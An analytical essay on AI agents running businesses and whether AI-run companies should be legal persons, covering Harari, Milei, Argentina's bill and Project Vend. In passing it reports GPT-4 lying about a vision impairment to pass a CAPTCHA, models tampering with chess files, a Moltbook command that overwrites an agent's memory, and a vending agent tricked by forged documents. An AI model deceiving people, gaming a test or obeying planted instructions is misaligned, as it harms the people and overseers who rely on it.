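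The philosopher Seth Lazar placed the affair somewhere between performance art, AI alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up an asset to sell it at a profit. He still thought it a serious foretaste of an economy that includes AI agents (Lazar 2024, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*). The bot contributed the name, the story and some of the advertising. People minted the coin and gave it a price by buying it. GOAT is therefore good evidence that an AI can write the story behind a currency, but not that computers can sustain a currency among themselves.

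Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, seemed to come closer. Within days, agents were posting about Crustafarianism, a religion with crustacean imagery. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes its five tenets, its doctrine that consciousness moults, and its promise of survival through backups of SOUL.md, the file that stores an agent's personality. The paper presents the religion as a spontaneous product of interaction among 27,269 agents, but it had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) left open whether the religious language came from people's prompts, the agents' interaction or both. Agents' interest in money was often merely mechanical, and three of the ten largest topics in that study consisted of formulaic commands for minting tokens.

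Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to estimate how much of this came from people. Moltbook agents normally woke on a timer every four hours or more, so evenly spaced posts suggest an agent acting on its own, and irregular ones suggest a person intervening. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

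Timing is a rough guide to human involvement. An agent might post irregularly for technical reasons, and a person can write a sermon into the instructions of an agent that then posts regularly. Li also looked for promotional wording and other signs of human involvement in the posts themselves, and found no significant association between these and irregular timing. But *Mind Viruses* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. A single agent had written most of the posts about Crustafarianism, and the study found that probably no idea had spread from agent to agent on Moltbook, despite several attempts. Crustafarianism's attempt included an installation command that would overwrite an agent's personality file and memory with the religion's text if the agent ran it.

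### Whose decisions are they?

These cases support the objection to Harari that AI systems carry out human mandates and that their tokens have value only because people accept them. Harari agrees about today's tokens. In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he describes bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies as stories whose value depends on people's belief.

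Harari's reply about mandates is that an agent chooses methods nobody specified. His usual example is social media. Companies told their algorithms to increase the time users spent on a platform, and he says the algorithms discovered that hate, fear and greed did this best. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage," he told Gardels. *Nexus* gives another example, from a test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers gave it the goal of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. Without being told to lie, GPT-4 got a human worker to help by pretending to have a vision impairment.

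The reply works against the idea that AI is only a tool, since a hired manager makes decisions even though the shareholders set the goal of profit. But choosing which posts to promote, or lying to one worker, is very different from founding a company. How much the reply proves also depends on how broad the agent's instructions are. An agent told to register a company under a given name creates it only in the sense that a clerk does. If it is told only to make money, and it decides that this requires a company or a coin, it has made the decision to create one, as Armand Peugeot did in 1896.

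The point about acceptance is harder for Harari to answer. If agents began paying each other in credits for computing time, the credits would be worth something to the agents even if no person had heard of them. But people would still own the computers, pay for the electricity, and be able to switch the computers off.

Harari accepts that a company can shut down one malfunctioning system, but he doesn't think anyone could in practice shut down billions of AI "bureaucrats" spread through banks, hospitals, schools and armies, any more than people a century ago could have stopped the Industrial Revolution. This is a claim about people's dependence on the agents, and it doesn't require the agents to believe in anything or to resist. A notary could end Peugeot S.A. overnight because another company was ready to take over everything it did. Anyone shutting down a network of agents that ran a country's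 payments would first need another way to process those payments.

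## Should companies run by AI be legal persons?

In *Nexus*, Harari asks what an AI could do with the rights that companies already have. His example is *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit what companies spend on political speech. An AI that could incorporate and make money might be able to use the same right.

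The ruling is narrower than Harari's talk of donations suggests. It protects spending that a company doesn't coordinate with a candidate, and American companies still can't give money directly to federal candidates. But they can give unlimited amounts to groups that campaign independently, so a rich AI-run company could legally have plenty of influence.

Harari broadened the argument in a January 2026 speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said AI systems are "obviously not persons", since they have no body or mind. But a legal person doesn't need either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a legal person, and so are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Until now, human executives, shareholders or trustees have made the decisions for all of them. Harari expects AI systems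 to be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and operate a corporation without such people.

At Davos, Harari said that legal personhood had been "just legal fiction" until now, because people made the decisions for a company like Alphabet. He used "fiction" somewhat differently in *Sapiens*, where Peugeot was a fiction because it existed only in shared belief. A company run by AI would still be a fiction in that sense, but human officers would no longer make its decisions.

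Harari also warned that governments might not be able to decide this independently. If the United States let millions of AI systems start companies, every other country would have to admit those companies or block them, and a country that blocked them might cut itself off from American finance.

### Amsterdam and Batavia

Argentina took up the idea before the United States did. On 4 June 2026 its president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, published an article in the Financial Times inviting AI companies to the country. According to the Buenos Aires Times article *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), they promised to leave AI unregulated and to create a new kind of company, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate, with or without human shareholders.

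They base their case on the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602. They credit it with introducing limited liability, which in their view released the investment that led to the Industrial Revolution. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* quotes their claim that for non-human corporations limited liability is "a precondition for their existence".

There is a good argument for limited liability here, because investors can't watch an AI agent all day or fully predict what it will do. Backing one would be reckless if they could lose their house, as Jean the wagon-maker could. If they can lose only the money they invest, they can back twenty agents and accept that most will fail. People might then try kinds of business that nobody would risk under their own name.

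But the Dutch East India Company is an odd model for deregulation, because its investors were buying shares in something close to a branch of government. The Dutch state gave it a monopoly on trade with Asia and the authority to build forts, raise soldiers and make treaties.

Harari replied to Milei in the same newspaper four days later, citing the same company against him. In *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), the article's Italian translation, Harari agrees that limited liability was one of history's great inventions and that AI-run companies might create enormous wealth. But he says the worst consequences of the Dutch invention fell on Jayakarta, now Jakarta. The company conquered the port in 1619, burned it down and built Batavia in its place, as the capital of an Asian empire run for shareholders. Historians call such a body a company-state. Harari fears an "AI-state",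 in effect governed by non-human corporations, which he thinks people might find even harder to rebel against. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the company also slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand that they trade with nobody else.

The history doesn't support Harari's argument very well either. The company could take Jayakarta because it had a fleet and a charter that let it make war, and nobody in Argentina has proposed giving those to software. Human beings also made all its decisions. A court could have imprisoned Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the governor-general who destroyed Jayakarta and led the conquest of the Banda Islands, but none did. Batavia is good evidence that a company can come to rule a place, but it gives little reason to think that human executives would have prevented it.

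### Prison and bankruptcy

Harari's main argument about the present day is that an AI, unlike a human chief executive, does not fear prison. The human wants the company to succeed and fears its bankruptcy, but cares more about avoiding ten years in prison. Harari adds that AI systems are willing to cheat, citing a 2025 study in which the non-profit Palisade Research had models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek play chess against a powerful program. Some of the models tampered with the game's files when they were losing. Harari asks readers to imagine that the game is market competition and the files are their country.

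Milei answered at length later in June. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports that he was surprised Harari objected to extending limited liability, which Harari had called one of humanity's most ingenious inventions in *Sapiens*. Milei argued that although nobody can jail an ordinary company, courts deter companies by fining them, seizing their assets and dissolving them. He said the same penalties could work on an AI agent if it valued "its own survival, continuity, or resources". He added that people exploit loopholes too, and nobody proposes abolishing companies because of it.

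He even thought AI agents might be more cautious than people, because they could calculate the consequences of their actions precisely, and he pointed to the law-abiding robots of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. (Many of those stories are about robots whose rules make them behave in ways nobody expected.)

Precise calculation doesn't make a company cautious if it has little to lose. Suppose an AI-run company owns $1 million. It can make another $3 million by selling a product that will do $20 million of damage, and there is a one-in-five chance that a court will find out and order it to pay for all the damage. If the company could pay in full, the expected penalty would be $4 million, more than the gain, so the sale wouldn't be worth making. But the company can't lose more than it has. If it sells the product, it has a four-in-five chance of ending up with $4 million and a one-in-five chance of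 ending up with nothing. That averages $3.2 million, compared with $1 million if it doesn't sell. On these figures, the company would need assets of at least $12 million before not selling left it as well off, on average, as selling.

The same arithmetic applies to companies run by people, but the threat of prison helps keep their managers honest when the risk of losing the company's money doesn't. Harari is therefore right that an AI-run company would lack an important deterrent. He also suggests that an AI might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death. Milei likewise assumes that the agent values survival, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The threat of dissolution works much better on a healthy company with a lot to protect than on one that is about to fail anyway.

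A legislature could make up for some of this without prison by requiring an AI-run company to hold a minimum amount of capital, or to buy insurance from a firm that would inspect its conduct before covering it. Either requirement would make experiments more expensive, which would conflict with a government's promise of low-cost experiments.

Milei's other argument is better. *Milei defendió las empresas gestionadas por IA y respondió a las críticas* (Kidd, 2026) reports him as saying that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, the case for legal personhood is stronger, because personhood would bring them under the law. AI agents may do business without being registered. If they run an unregistered business that trades in cryptocurrency, which would be an inter-computer entity in Harari's sense, a court has no address to send a summons to and no bank account to freeze.

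But registration would attract the agents that need a bank account and a reputation, while those trying to avoid the law could stay unregistered. Registration could also leave victims worse off. Today, someone harmed by an AI agent can try to sue the person or firm that deployed it. If the agent belonged to a non-human corporation with no owners, the victim could recover only what the corporation had.

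### Persons for a purpose

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors, proposes granting some parts of legal personhood and not others, a possibility that neither Harari nor Milei discusses much. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, meaning rights and responsibilities, that a society gives to an entity to solve a particular problem. On this view, a society can decide that an AI can be sued without first establishing whether it is conscious or "really" a person.

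The law already has partial persons of this sort. In maritime law, a creditor can sue a ship itself, have it arrested in port and have a court sell it, even if the owner is abroad or unknown, but the ship has no political rights. A legislature could likewise let an AI agent hold a deposit from which courts would compensate its victims, without giving it the right to fund election campaigns. This would address Harari's worry about *Citizens United* more directly than a general ban on AI personhood, though US judges might later extend its rights, as they did with companies.

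A deposit is useful only if a court knows whose it is. An AI agent can copy itself, split into several agents or disappear, so a victim may be unable to tell which agent did the harm. In *How to Count AIs* (March 2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Every action taken on its behalf would count as its own, however many copies of the software took part, and a court could seize its assets.

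The A-corp addresses a weakness in Milei's account of dissolution, which is that dissolving a company does not hurt its agents if they can start another the next morning. An A-corp's agents would lose the property and reputation that let them pursue their goals if it were dissolved. They would also have a reason to keep careless or hostile agents away from its accounts. This works only if the agents care about what the A-corp owns and courts can stop them from moving its money elsewhere first. The human owners matter here because the state can find them.

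### Someone to answer for it

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argued in 2026 that whether anyone can enforce the law against an entity matters more than whether the law calls it a person. Non-human persons have always acted through human officeholders, and the law could reach those people. A Hindu deity may own a temple's land, for example, but a human manager looks after it, and worshippers can take the manager to court for misusing it. Similarly, a company pays a fine because a finance director who ignored the court's order could be personally punished.

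Harari largely agrees about the history. In a statement quoted in HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, he says that companies "still have humans on their boards", whereas nobody would supervise AI agents with rights of their own. He concludes that AI should not have legal personhood. Rajagopalan's argument suggests requiring a human officeholder instead. Refusing personhood to AI wouldn't help much if agents could work through companies whose directors never checked what the agents did.

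The Argentine government moved towards her position during the summer. Its bill to replace the 1972 companies law went to Congress in late May, before the Financial Times article. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), the bill allowed "automated companies" that algorithms or AI systems could run without employees. It also recognised decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which follow rules written in software and record their transactions on a blockchain. An automated company would own its assets and owe its debts like any other company, with limited liability. The original text let AI systems take administrative decisions without requiring any human to be responsible for them.

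Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (La Nación, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Critics raised money laundering, jobs and the state's ability to supervise the companies, but the government had the most trouble with liability. When the committee returned to the bill in August, its vice-chair, Daniel Bensusán, objected that nobody would be held responsible if an automated company did harm (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*, 2026).

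The government backed down on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called the change radical and said it ruled out companies with no human participation. Ten days later, Bullrich was still negotiating changes to win enough votes, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026).

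The concession may be smaller than it sounds. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but she also said the board should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. If the final wording allowed that, one company could supply the responsible director for thousands of automated ones, and a victim would have to find out who was behind it. The senators would need to specify that a human being must be ultimately responsible.

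Even a human director can be a figurehead. Some people in offshore financial centres make a living by lending their names to hundreds of companies whose business they hardly know. Imprisoning a director who signs whatever the software recommends may satisfy the public, but it won't prevent much harm. Bullrich's requirement of competence helps for this reason, and it would help more if the director also had the power to stop the agents and enough time to understand what they were doing. The faster the agents make decisions, the harder they are to supervise. Requiring a human officer therefore works best for companies that act slowly enough for the officer to follow, but slowing down would lose them some of the advantage of using AI.

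### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow something very similar to a non-human corporation through the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out how it will run. Bayern's method has four steps.

1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
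2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The person resigns as a member without naming a successor.

The LLC would then have property and a binding agreement to follow the software, but no owners who could change it. The software would still not be a legal person, but it would control one, which could be just as good for most practical purposes.

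The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, because the statute lists the rules that an agreement may not change and this isn't among them. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined the argument in 2018, thought courts were unlikely to accept it. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, and a judge may well doubt that it can still bind a company that has none. Legislators also presumably expected companies to use the ninety days to look for a new member.

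Lawyers have suggested getting around the problem by making two LLCs each other's only member and having the human founder leave both. Each company would then have a member, though no person would own either. But American banks must generally identify a human being who controls a company before they open an account for it, and neither LLC could honestly name one. The scheme is more plausible for a company that holds cryptocurrency, or one that opened its account before the founder left.

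Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws under which AI can't be a legal person. These laws would stop a judge from treating a chatbot as a plaintiff, but they don't obviously affect Bayern's company, since the legal person there is the LLC. A state that wanted to prevent memberless companies would do better to amend its LLC statute so that no agreement could override the ninety-day limit, and to require a human somewhere in the chain of ownership.

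### A vending machine and a shop

All these proposals assume that an AI can run a business. In 2025 Anthropic, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs, tested this in Project Vend by putting a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. At one point it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

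In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, the shop had newer models and better tools for tracking costs, and it mostly stopped losing money. But Claudius was still ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered an employee a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal installed a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters got it to give away its goods by using forged board documents and other tricks.

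The models in these trials are now old, so their poor bargaining is probably weak evidence of what current models could do. The forged documents are more relevant to the legal dispute. A human manager who received a strange order from the board could call a director to check it. In a company with no human directors, the agent might have nobody to call, so fooling the agent would be enough to fool the whole company.

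In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with human employees. It took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told an agent called Luna to make a profit. Luna chose what to sell, then interviewed and hired staff. Another agent managed a café in Stockholm and ordered far more supplies than a small café could use. Luna's staff took instructions from an AI, but their formal employer was Andon Labs, so they could have sued an ordinary company run by people for any unpaid wages.
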